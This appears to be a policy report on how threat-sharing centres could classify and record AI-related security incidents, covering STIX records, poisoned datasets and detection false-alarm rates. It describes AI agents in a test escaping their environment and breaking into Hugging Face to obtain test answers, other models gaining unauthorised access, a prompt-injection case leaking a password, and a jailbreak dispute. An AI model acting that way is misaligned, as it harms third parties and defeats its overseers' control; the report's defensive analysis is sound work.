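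Attackers can hide from both an AI provider and its customer by using the customer's stolen account. An API key is a secret code that identifies the customer when software connects to a paid AI service. A ShinyHunters affiliate stole one victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the provider's records, this activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer. The customer could have identified the requests that were not its own, but would have needed the usage records to do so. Anthropic also describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

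Even a provider that monitors its own model closely may see only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different models for different parts of an operation. The 2025 edition found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods, which means much of an attack may never involve a model. The system behind the attack on French websites also used models that ran on the attackers' own computers, where no provider could monitor them.

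Providers already share some of what they find. Anthropic passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" and published indicators of compromise for several groups. But the provider decides who counts as a partner, and may not include a company with only one accountant on the gang's list.

### When the use of AI is worth recording

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a September 2026 warning by Google's researchers. If they are right, a yes-or-no label for AI use would soon apply to nearly every report and would no longer help sort them.

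The label could also produce misleading statistics. Suppose attackers use AI in 80 of every 100 attacks, but victims recognise it only one time in ten. The centre will record eight AI-enabled attacks. If better tools let victims recognise it one time in five the following year, the centre will record 16, and such attacks will appear to have doubled even though the attackers have changed nothing. The record therefore needs an "unknown" option and a note of the evidence, such as a provider's logs, traces in the code or a guess from the writing style. The same problem affects the White House task force's idea of encouraging banks to report AI-powered attacks, because a bank often can't recognise one.

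Recording AI use is most useful when it would change what the recipients of a warning do, or whom the centre contacts. If malware rewrites itself after detection, members can expect its fingerprints to stop matching quickly. An attack that takes three hours may justify letting software lock suspicious accounts without waiting for an analyst. If the evidence points to a particular model, the centre can ask its provider to close the account and look for other targets. A phishing email that merely sounds as if a chatbot wrote it would change neither, so the water company could report it as ordinary phishing.

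A centre that wants to follow trends should also record how much of an attack ran without human direction. The Chinese espionage campaign of November 2025 scored 100, the maximum, on Anthropic's risk scale, but it used only 30 ATT&CK techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attributed the score to the software that the attackers had built around the model, which let the AI choose and link the steps itself. ATT&CK had no identifier for this behaviour at the time. MITRE has since added AI-enabled techniques, but a list of techniques still doesn't show how many of them a person directed.

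### What industry ISACs do about AI

Industry centres were working on AI well before the government proposed a new one. In February 2024 a working group at FS-ISAC, the financial services centre, published *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI*, which covered all three categories. It dealt with phishing, malware and faked video made with AI, as well as prompt injection and the poisoning of training data. It also included subjects that most security centres would leave to others, such as biased models and copyright claims.

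FS-ISAC reported in the paper that most operational use of AI by attackers was still "limited and primarily related to social engineering" (deceiving people). It thought that attackers still needed some technical skill to check and correct AI-written code, and that criminal chatbots such as FraudGPT were probably just passing requests to ordinary models through stolen accounts. Two and a half years later, Anthropic and Google were documenting attacks in which AI did nearly all the work. The paper shows that an industry ISAC can advise its members on every category, but producing advice is easier than maintaining a steady supply of reports. FS-ISAC drew its examples of AI-enabled attacks from outside researchers, security companies and the press.

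IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology companies, has since set up dedicated forums for AI-related threats. Its technical committee and special interest groups often discuss these threats, and it exchanges intelligence with other centres through the National Council of ISACs. IT-ISAC doesn't say how many reports its members share or whether AI developers supply any.

At a conference in March 2026, representatives of three other ISACs described efforts to understand how AI could help them analyse and distribute intelligence (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* reports that Health-ISAC was considering using AI to send alerts faster and compile public information into daily reports. Its president, Denise Anderson, also chairs the National Council of ISACs, which was considering a cross-sector group on AI. Such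 a group could connect the existing centres without creating another membership organisation.

### IT-ISAC's objection to a new centre

IT-ISAC cites this existing work in its case against the AI-ISAC. It argues that AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and that phishing and custom malware have no ISACs of their own. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and help them decide which matter most. Industry-specific ISACs also know how a threat affects their members' systems. If the government has intelligence on AI-driven threats, it can already share it through channels that ISACs trust.

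The argument about tools is persuasive for ordinary AI-enabled attacks. A hospital needs to know that someone is stealing its staff's logins, and the advice is much the same whether or not the attacker used a chatbot. The argument becomes more persuasive as AI use spreads, because if nearly all attackers use AI, a centre for AI-enabled attacks would have to cover nearly all cybercrime, which the ISACs already do.

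AI-assisted attacks differ from other phishing and malware in who holds the evidence. A criminal who asks a commercial model to write malware leaves a record with one of a small number of AI companies, whereas writing it by hand on a private computer leaves no record with a supplier. The difference is one of degree, because email and cloud companies can also see some of what attackers do on their services. Still, an AI provider may learn of a planned attack before any victim does, at a stage when an industry ISAC that relies on its members' networks would not see it.

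The argument about government channels doesn't address this problem, because the evidence belongs to companies. Developers have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, but its June 2026 testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, mentions only six member firms. Hospitals, banks and water companies are outside the Forum. In May 2026 a group of trade associations used the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* to ask the government to encourage "voluntary structured and sustained engagement" between AI developers, policymakers and critical infrastructure. This suggests that the associations found the existing contacts inadequate, but such engagement doesn't require a new ISAC. Developers could send warnings to the National Council of ISACs or join existing centres.

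Supporters of a new centre can also point to the scale and speed of recent attacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an alliance of agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI might overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months. When attacks take only hours, automatic alerts become more valuable than weekly calls, and repairs become more urgent. But a hospital would need faster alerts for every kind of attack, and adding an organisation between the AI developer and the hospital could slow a warning down. A new centre would save time only if it gave developers one place to report and automatically passed their warnings to the industry ISACs.

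IT-ISAC's objection that AI is just another tool also applies to only part of what the AI-ISAC might do. IT-ISAC interpreted the Action Plan as proposing a centre for "AI-driven threats", but the plan's wording can also include flaws in models and poisoned data, where the AI system is the target rather than the tool.

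## Incidents that fit several categories or none

An AI system can be the target at one step of an attack and play no part in the next. But members report whole incidents, so a centre needs a rule for classifying those whose steps belong in different categories. It also needs a place to record events that fit no category.

### An invented case with several possible labels

In this invented case, a company's accounting department has an AI agent that answers suppliers' questions. The agent looks things up in a shared folder of contracts and manuals, and it has logins for several company systems so that it can check payments. A criminal emails the department a supplier handbook containing hidden text, and a clerk saves it to the folder. Days later, the agent opens the handbook to answer a question and follows an instruction in the hidden text to send the payroll server's password to an outside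 address. The criminal logs in and copies the payroll records.

| Step | Target | Tool | Stage of the model's life | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The criminal plants the handbook | The documents that the agent reads | Hidden text, which a person or a chatbot may have written | Deployment | Make the agent misperform |
| The agent sends out the password | The agent | The same hidden text | Deployment | Extract restricted information |
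| The criminal copies the payroll records | An ordinary server | A stolen password | Does not apply | Steal data |

The first two steps exploit a flaw in a model. The third is an ordinary intrusion, and it counts as an AI-enabled attack only if the criminal used AI, which the company may never find out. The case is not poisoning, because nobody trained the agent's model on the folder, but a hurried employee might report it that way because most people would call the handbook a poisoned document.

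If the centre allowed only one label, that label would determine who heard about the case.

| Single label | Who gets the warning | What they can do | Who misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a model | The agent's developer and its other customers | Take passwords away from the agent and search their folders for the handbook | Companies without the agent that the same criminal is attacking |
| Poisoning | Organisations that train models | Search their training data, where they will find nothing | Nearly everyone at risk |
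| AI-enabled attack or ordinary intrusion | Members of industry ISACs | Block the criminal's addresses and check their logs | The developer, and customers who don't belong to an ISAC |

A warning labelled both "flaw in a model" and "ordinary intrusion" would reach the developer and the ISACs. But a bank that doesn't use the agent would have to read about hidden text to find the one network address it needs. The centre could instead write separate, linked records for the weakness and the theft, as Bieringer and colleagues do in their reporting taxonomy.

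### An intrusion that no person intended

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took internal data and login details. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole operation to autonomous AI agents. The company didn't know which model powered the agents or who was running them, and it had reported the case to law enforcement. An analyst reading the disclosure would reasonably have classified the incident as an AI-enabled attack by an unknown attacker.

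Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in a test environment it believed was isolated. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI said the models did this because they were pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal".

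After that announcement, none of the three categories fitted well. An AI-enabled attack needs an attacker who uses AI as a tool, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Nor was the case an attack on a flaw in a model, because no outsider had manipulated the models through their inputs. Poisoning seems a closer but still imperfect match. The agents got in through a "malicious dataset", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes them as "poisoning a dataset", but they used the dataset to attack the computer that processed it, and no model learned from it.

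The closest existing term is NIST, NSA and CISA's "SI control incident", which covers significant actions that nobody told an agent to take. Even this term takes some judgement to apply, because OpenAI had told its models to attack the targets in the test, and the models extended the task to a real company. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, contrast the case with the Chinese espionage campaign of November 2025, which people directed and oversaw.

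Hugging Face's users and other AI developers needed different information about the incident. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity, which is good advice after almost any breach. Other AI developers needed to check whether their own agents could leave a test environment, and whether anyone would notice. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that within two weeks Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests. A centre that labelled the Hugging Face case only as an AI-enabled attack would have had no particular reason to warn developers about their tests.

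Someone can be responsible for an incident even when there is no attacker. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that describing the AI as acting on its own deflects some of the criticism from OpenAI, because switching off safeguards is "a human decision". OpenAI's later technical report gives this view some support. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged agents' activity in a related test on 27 June, but the test continued until an internal service failed on 4 July. OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued their goal in ways OpenAI did not want) as a failure of security. A centre therefore needs to record who operated the AI separately from whether anyone intended the harm.

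The law already separates whether a breach occurred from whether someone committed a crime. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) points out that European and British data protection rules define a breach by the security failure and its consequences, including accidental ones, so a victim's duty to report does not depend on there being a human attacker. Offences under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, by contrast, depend on what a person knew and intended, and no court has tested how the Act applies to an autonomous agent. A sharing centre is in a similar position to the data protection regulator, because its members need a warning whether or not anyone committed a crime.

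Rules for AI developers don't guarantee that a centre will hear about such an event. Covino and colleagues judged that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. They propose a standard format for alerts about AI agents. They also propose an exchange through which large model and cloud providers would detect and disrupt agents that attack others.

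R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* (2025) suggests another way to sort agent failures, by dividing an agent into parts that perceive, reason, act and remember. In the invented case, the failure begins in perception, when the agent reads the handbook, and causes harm through action, when the agent sends the password. In the Hugging Face case, the models chose a harmful way to complete their task and were able to carry it out, though nobody had tampered with what they perceived. Sorting failures this way helps a developer decide where to add a safeguard, but it doesn't show whether an adversary was involved, so it can't replace a question about intent.

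Dividing the work between "security" and "safety" bodies would also leave some incidents belonging to both. According to LawAI, Germany is planning an AI institute whose initial core would cover security under the federal cybersecurity office and safety under the network regulator, though LawAI considers the institute's scope unsettled. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company, for example, would concern both agencies.

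### A flaw, a misuse or a dangerous capability

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both versions. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

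Public accounts of the government's reasons point to three different categories. In a statement quoted in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks described a flaw, writing that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would make the incident a case of misuse. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official's explanation concerned the model's capabilities. The official said other models did not pose the same risk because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

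The dispute was mainly about how much the flaw mattered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the same models could repeat the test.

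If the test is right, the jailbreak gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere, but the model itself could still be harmful. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 can't fully explain the order. The official's argument about capability better explains why Mythos 5 was included. The misuse explanation has the least public evidence. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic told it that the White House had never raised Chinese access in talks with the company.

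A centre would have had to send a different warning for each explanation. Anthropic and its customers would need to know about a flaw in the safeguards. Possible victims would need to know how the suspected group operated. If the concern was the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, software suppliers and infrastructure operators would need to prepare for more frequent fixes, even if the jailbreak no longer worked.

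Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that separates some of these questions. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in Anthropic's draft runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
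- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so a record needs to include the date of the rating and the tools used for comparison.

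On this scale, the argument over Fable 5 would have been largely about the first score, which outsiders could check by testing other models. The scale would not have settled whether the government should restrict the underlying model, because it rates jailbreaks rather than models.

### Abilities without an attack, and harm beyond computers

Suppose a developer learns in testing that its next model can find vulnerabilities in payroll software that no existing tool detects. Nobody has attacked anyone, and the model has no flaw, since it is doing what the developer asked. None of the three categories covers the finding, but the payroll software's supplier would benefit from knowing about it before criminals get a similar model.

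Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a process for such cases in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability is one that can be used both to protect and to harm. Under the proposal, whoever finds evidence of one reports it to a coordinator, which passes important reports to people who can prepare a defence. In the payroll example, the developer would tell the coordinator, which could alert the supplier and the cybersecurity agencies before the model was released.

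The process resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a supplier can close the case by publishing a fix for a software flaw. But an ability to find flaws is also useful to defenders, so the developer may not want to remove it, and other developers will probably achieve it too. The report mainly gives recipients time to prepare, so its value depends on how early the finder sends it and whether they can act on a warning that doesn't specify an attacker, target or date.

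Some pieces of such a system exist in the United States. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Covino, O'Brien and colleagues want the framework to apply as soon as a company starts using a model internally. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for this, because the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a duty triggered by a planned release would not have covered it.

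Misuse for biological or chemical weapons also falls largely outside the three categories. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a dangerous pathogen, the centre can record a flaw in the model. But if the chatbot helps without a jailbreak, there may be no such flaw, and nobody has attacked a computer. Anthropic's severity scale doesn't apply either, because it measures only help with cyberattacks.

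The organisations that could act on such a report are also different. They include health authorities, chemical suppliers and companies that make DNA to order, few of which would join a centre for AI security. The contents are also harder to share. A malware sample helps members block the malware, but a copy of dangerous laboratory advice gives most of them nothing to block and could help a reader who wants to cause harm. A centre without specialists in these fields could record that it received a report, restrict access to the details and pass them to an agency with the expertise. O'Brien and colleagues' process could also be used for such reports, since it is not limited to abilities useful in hacking.

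### One label, several labels or separate fields

A centre could handle all these cases by giving each report one primary label, allowing several labels, or using a separate field for each sorting question. The table lists the drawbacks of each option.

| Remedy | Cost to the reporter | Cost to analysts | What happens to the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One primary label | One choice, but a hard one when several labels fit | Little data entry, but they must write and enforce rules for choosing, and move reports when the facts change | It reaches either the agent's users or the ISACs |
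| Several labels | Easy to add labels, with a temptation to tick everything | They must remove weak labels, avoid double counting and decide which recipients need which details | It reaches both groups, with much irrelevant detail |
| Separate fields | The longest form, with questions the reporter often cannot answer yet | They must complete and update every field and maintain rules for sending warnings | It reaches both groups, and each can get the part it needs |

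Separate fields take the most working time. If a centre received 2,000 reports a year and an analyst needed two minutes to settle each question (both figures are invented), one label per report would take about 67 hours a year and five fields would take about 333. The real difference may be smaller, because an analyst choosing one label for the invented case still has to consider the target, tool and goal, and then discards most of the answers.

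More fields also give analysts more chances to disagree. If two analysts agree on each of five fields 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will produce identical records only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Anyone measuring their agreement would have to check Cohen's kappa for each field separately. But if the rule for sending a warning depends only on the target, the warning can still reach the right people when analysts disagree about the attacker's goal.

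Fields are most useful when the facts change. The next table shows how a centre could have recorded the Hugging Face intrusion using the two companies' statements.

| Field | 16 July | 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder reach? | Hugging Face's servers, some internal data and login details | The same, and parts of OpenAI's research environment |
| Did AI carry out the intrusion? | Yes, from start to finish | Yes |
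| Who operated the AI? | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Did a person intend the intrusion? | Unknown | No, according to OpenAI |
| What was the goal? | Unknown | To get the answers to a test |

With fields, the centre only had to fill in the unknowns, instead of withdrawing a single label, "AI-enabled attack", and finding a replacement. The new answer about intent could then have triggered a warning to other AI developers. Without an "unknown" option, a reporter on 16 July would probably have guessed that the intruder was a criminal or a foreign government.

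Fields help only if they record the right distinctions. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has fields for the industry, the type of harm, the severity and the system's task, among others. Malfunction and misuse call for different warnings, but the explanatory text attributes the breach to the AI system's "malfunction or misuse", and no field separates the two.

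To limit the work for victims, a centre could ask them only what happened, which systems it affected and whether they know of any AI involvement. Its analysts would fill in the remaining fields and use the answers to assign a simple label for members who want one. When the centre adds a field, such as one for intent, it should mark older records "not asked" instead of "no". Otherwise, a search for unintended intrusions will suggest that none occurred before the field was added.

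## How a threat becomes a record that others can use

Separate fields help members only if their software can read them. If the centre's form has a field called "target" and a bank's system calls it "affected asset", someone at the bank must copy each answer across by hand. STIX, a standard machine-readable format for threat intelligence, avoids this by giving everyone the same fields. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines the format, which the standards body OASIS maintains. A companion standard, TAXII, covers how to send the records between organisations.

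### What a STIX record contains

A STIX report consists of small objects with links between them. Nineteen types of object represent what analysts reason about, such as a threat actor, a campaign, a piece of malware or a vulnerability. Another 18 types record facts observed on a computer or network, such as a file, an email message or a network address. For the phishing campaign against the conference attendees, an analyst might create one object for the campaign, one for the malware and one for each sender's address. Relationship objects then connect them with a verb. For example, an indicator "indicates" a piece of malware, and a campaign "uses" a server.

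Each of the analysts' objects must have a type, a version of the standard, a unique identifier, and the times it was created and last modified. Optional fields include a confidence score from 0 to 100, markings that limit who may see the object, and the creator's identity, which a victim can leave out to stay anonymous. If an indicator turns out to match harmless files, its creator can set the "revoked" field to "true", and members' software can stop blocking those files. Revocation is permanent, so a creator who changes their mind must issue a new object.

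### A record for a poisoned dataset

Suppose the accounting department trained its spam filter on a public collection of 100,000 labelled emails. Someone had slipped 300 fraudulent invoices into the November version, all marked "safe" and containing the phrase "settlement desk nine". A filter trained on this version lets through any message with that phrase. To warn others who downloaded the file, the centre could issue the following indicator, which uses real fields with values invented for this example.

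| Field | Value | Required? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| type | `indicator` | Yes | Determines which other fields the object can have |
| spec_version | `2.1` | Yes | Identifies the version of STIX |
| id | `indicator--` followed by a unique code | Yes | Lets other objects refer to this one |
| created, modified | `2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z` | Yes | Distinguish this version from later ones |
| name | Poisoned November copy of a public email collection | No | Helps people recognise the indicator |
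| description | 300 fraudulent invoices marked "safe"; filters trained on the file pass any message containing "settlement desk nine" | No | Explains the threat to people |
| pattern | `[file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '3fa9…']` | Yes | The test that members' software runs |
| pattern_type | `stix` | Yes | Identifies the language of the pattern |
| valid_from | `2026-11-14T00:00:00Z` | Yes | The date from which the indicator applies |
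| confidence | `90` | No | How sure the centre is |

SHA-256 is a common way to calculate a file's cryptographic hash. A member's software can hash every file in its training folders and raise an alert if one matches a hash in a shared record.

The indicator works just as it would for malware, which is convenient but misleading. Deleting malware that nobody has run solves the problem, but deleting the email collection doesn't repair a filter that has already been trained on it. Members therefore need to know more than whether they have the file, and STIX has a standard way to record only some of that extra information.

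| What a member needs to know | Where it can go in STIX | Can software use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it has the file | The indicator's pattern | Yes |
| Where the file came from | A web address object | Yes |
| Which technique the attacker used | An attack pattern object | Yes, if members use the same catalogue |
| The trigger and its effect | The description | Not reliably |
| How many examples are poisoned, and what the clean ones are like | The description | Not reliably |
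| Which models learned from the file | The description, because STIX has no object type for a model | Not reliably |

The third row is now easier to fill. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that MITRE has converted the ATLAS matrix to STIX and combined it with the ATT&CK data. The centre can therefore link its indicator to the ATLAS entry for poisoning instead of writing its own definition.

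For the last three rows, the centre could define an extension, a set of extra fields that STIX allows anyone to add. One field could record the trigger and another the number of poisoned examples. But an extension is useful only to members whose software supports it, so competing extensions would bring back the problem that STIX was meant to solve.

Reports of whole incidents have even less structure. OASIS calls the incident object a "stub", and the only fields specific to it are a name and a description. Without an extension, all the answers about the Hugging Face intrusion, including who operated the AI and whether anyone intended the break-in, would have to go into one block of text.

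### Attempts to fill the gaps

Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal (2022) made an early attempt to extend STIX to AI in *CTI4AI*. To produce an attack they could report, they first attacked a model themselves. They chose ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition design, trained on a standard collection of small pictures. They used the fast gradient method, which calculates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 90.74 per cent to 44.41 per cent.

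Their prototype then encoded the finding in a version of STIX with five new types of object:

- **AI attack:** the type of attack, such as evasion, poisoning or copying a model.
- **AI attack pattern:** the way in which adversaries try to compromise the model.
- **Affected user personas:** the kinds of people at risk, such as average users or security researchers.
- **AI paradigms under threat:** how the developer built the model and where it runs, for example in the cloud.
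- **AI use cases:** what the system does, and whether that is sensitive for security.

With these objects, the centre could record that the email collection was a case of poisoning and that it threatened a security product. But none of the five is meant for a dataset or a trigger, so the most useful details would still end up in the description. The example record also shows the danger of borrowing fields designed for another purpose, because it gives "personal-gain" as the primary motivation for an attack that was the researchers' own test. Nguyen and colleagues called the system a work in progress and wrote that the format needed further development to handle complex intelligence.

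Three years later, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* made a broader but less detailed proposal. It recommends adding fields to STIX and TAXII that match Cisco's own list of threats, so that existing sharing systems can carry reports of model poisoning and prompt injection, but it doesn't define those fields. Its main contribution to a record is a set of identifiers for 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The email collection would get the identifier AITech-6.1, "training data poisoning".

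That label is somewhat imprecise, since Cisco's entry also includes "knowledge base poisoning", which Japan AISI lists separately because it leaves the training data clean. The report also uses some identifiers inconsistently. The main text uses AITech-1.3 for prompt injection involving several agents, while the appendix uses it for "goal manipulation". A person would notice the mismatch, but software that matches records by number would treat the two as the same threat.

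CISA took a less technical approach in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, written with government, foreign and industry partners and published in January 2025. The playbook encourages companies that supply, develop or use AI to share information voluntarily, and includes checklists for reporting. These help people remember what to include during an attack, but someone still has to convert the answers into data fields. CISA has since archived its announcement of the playbook, and warns that archived material may not reflect current policy.

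A company needs to know what data a product's models were trained on to check such a record against a product it has bought. Colter and colleagues recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and other components in a product. If the spam filter's supplier had provided one, a customer could search it for the email collection without having a copy of the collection.

### Which indicators exist for AI

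The most direct study of what such records should contain is *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a literature review by four researchers at Orange Innovation Poland, part of the telecoms company Orange. They searched the academic databases Google Scholar and Scopus for six phrases, such as "AI incidents" and "AI vulnerabilities", and followed up the references in the papers they found. They read each paper for frameworks, data sources, indicators of compromise and uses in security tools. They followed published guidelines for systematic reviews but don't report how many papers they found or which they excluded, so it is hard to judge how complete the review is.

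According to its abstract, the paper offers concrete indicators for different phases of the AI supply chain. It mentions several kinds but doesn't list them by phase, so the table below sorts them that way.

| Stage | Indicators mentioned | Actual examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Unusual patterns in a dataset | None |
| Training | Modified training scripts | None |
| Finished model | Suspicious weights, hashes of files | Hashes of four malicious files |
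| Distribution | Names of repositories, network addresses | Two repositories on Hugging Face and five network addresses |
| Use | Unusual outputs | None |

All the examples concern malicious models that security companies found on Hugging Face. Some model files can run code when someone opens them, so an attacker can use one to deliver malware. These indicators therefore resemble the ones ISACs already exchange. They would help a company avoid a malicious file, but not recognise a model with a backdoor in its behaviour.

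The network addresses may also be out of date. Four of the five come from one company's investigation of nine malicious models. Two of the four have no recorded attack dates, and the other two were last seen in attacks in 2019 and 2022. Two of the four belong to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea, so a member who blocked them might cut off legitimate users. In STIX, an indicator stays valid indefinitely unless its creator sets an expiry date.

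Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that current sources provide a foundation but are incomplete. They leave future research to define indicators of model tampering and test them in practice.

### Matching a new file to a known one

Since an exact hash misses even slightly altered copies, Krawczyk and colleagues recommend combining exact searches with methods that find similar files.

One option is a fuzzy hash, an approximate fingerprint that security companies already use for malware. It summarises many small pieces of a file, so a small change to the file changes only a small part of the fingerprint. Two well-known versions are TLSH and LZJD. STIX lets producers name their own type of hash in a record, so a centre could include a fuzzy hash alongside the exact one.

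Deep hashing uses a neural network to do something similar. The network converts features such as a model's weights, its layout or a summary of a dataset into a short string of ones and zeros. Similar models get similar strings. To compare two strings, software counts the positions in which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position, so their distance is 1. If the centre treated any distance of 2 or less as a match, this pair would match.

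Another way is to compare meaning. A language model can convert a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If a known malicious prompt has the vector (3, 4) and a new prompt has (4, 3), the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. A prompt with the vector (−4, 3) would score 0, meaning it has nothing in common with the known one by this measure.

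| Method | What it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical copies | Any change to the file defeats it |
| Fuzzy hash | Files with most of the same contents | Can't tell a small malicious change from a harmless one |
| Deep hash | Models or datasets with similar features | Depends on the features that the network learned to notice |
| Vector similarity | Texts with similar meanings | Also matches innocent texts on the same subject |

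Vector similarity could link a distiller's many variations on one prompt, but it would also link them to ordinary customers' questions on the same subject.

The poisoned email collection is a hard case for approximate fingerprints. Only 300 of its 100,000 messages are malicious, so the November version is 99.7 per cent the same as a clean one. A fuzzy hash that recognises altered copies of the poisoned file will probably also match the clean version, so members would discard good data. It would be better to fingerprint the 300 messages separately. Members could then search any dataset for them, including one assembled from several sources. Vector similarity might find reworded copies, but it would also match some genuine invoices.

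### Why most alerts can be false

Approximate matching always produces some false alarms, and when attacks are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. In an invented example, a centre checks 100,000 model files a month, of which 10 are malicious. If its software detects 90 per cent of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it flags 9 malicious files and about 1,000 harmless ones.

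The software finds 9 of the 10 malicious files. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Of roughly 1,009 alerts, only 9 are real, which is less than 1 per cent. In general:

share of alerts that are real = (d × r) / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

Here d is the detection rate, r is the share of files that are malicious and f is the false-alarm rate. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes, the month's alerts take 168 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a month.

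Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would leave about 10 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be real. The centre could require a closer match before raising an alert, but it would miss more altered copies. It could also run a second test on the files the first one flagged. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones would remain. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest combining the scores of several methods. This would help less if the methods all relied on the same features, because they would tend to get the same files wrong.

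To measure its false-alarm rate, a centre needs many examples that it knows to be harmless, and these are scarce. Krawczyk and colleagues cite HiddenLayer, an AI security company that has reviewed public prompt injection datasets. One set that HiddenLayer recommends has 5,000 prompts, of which 3,000 are harmless. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent would most likely flag none of the harmless prompts, but a detector with a rate several times higher might also flag none. The largest set in the review has 602,000 prompts, but HiddenLayer doesn't recommend it because it has no labels and covers a narrow range of attacks.

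A centre can limit the damage by letting members' software block exact matches automatically while an analyst checks approximate ones. Members can use the confidence field in STIX to set such a rule, provided the centre assigns the scores consistently.

### What the existing databases hold

A centre could start with the records already in AVID. In March 2026 AVID had 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. It also had 10 reports, the latest two from 2025. AVID adds records too slowly to be a source of warnings, but it can serve as a reference.

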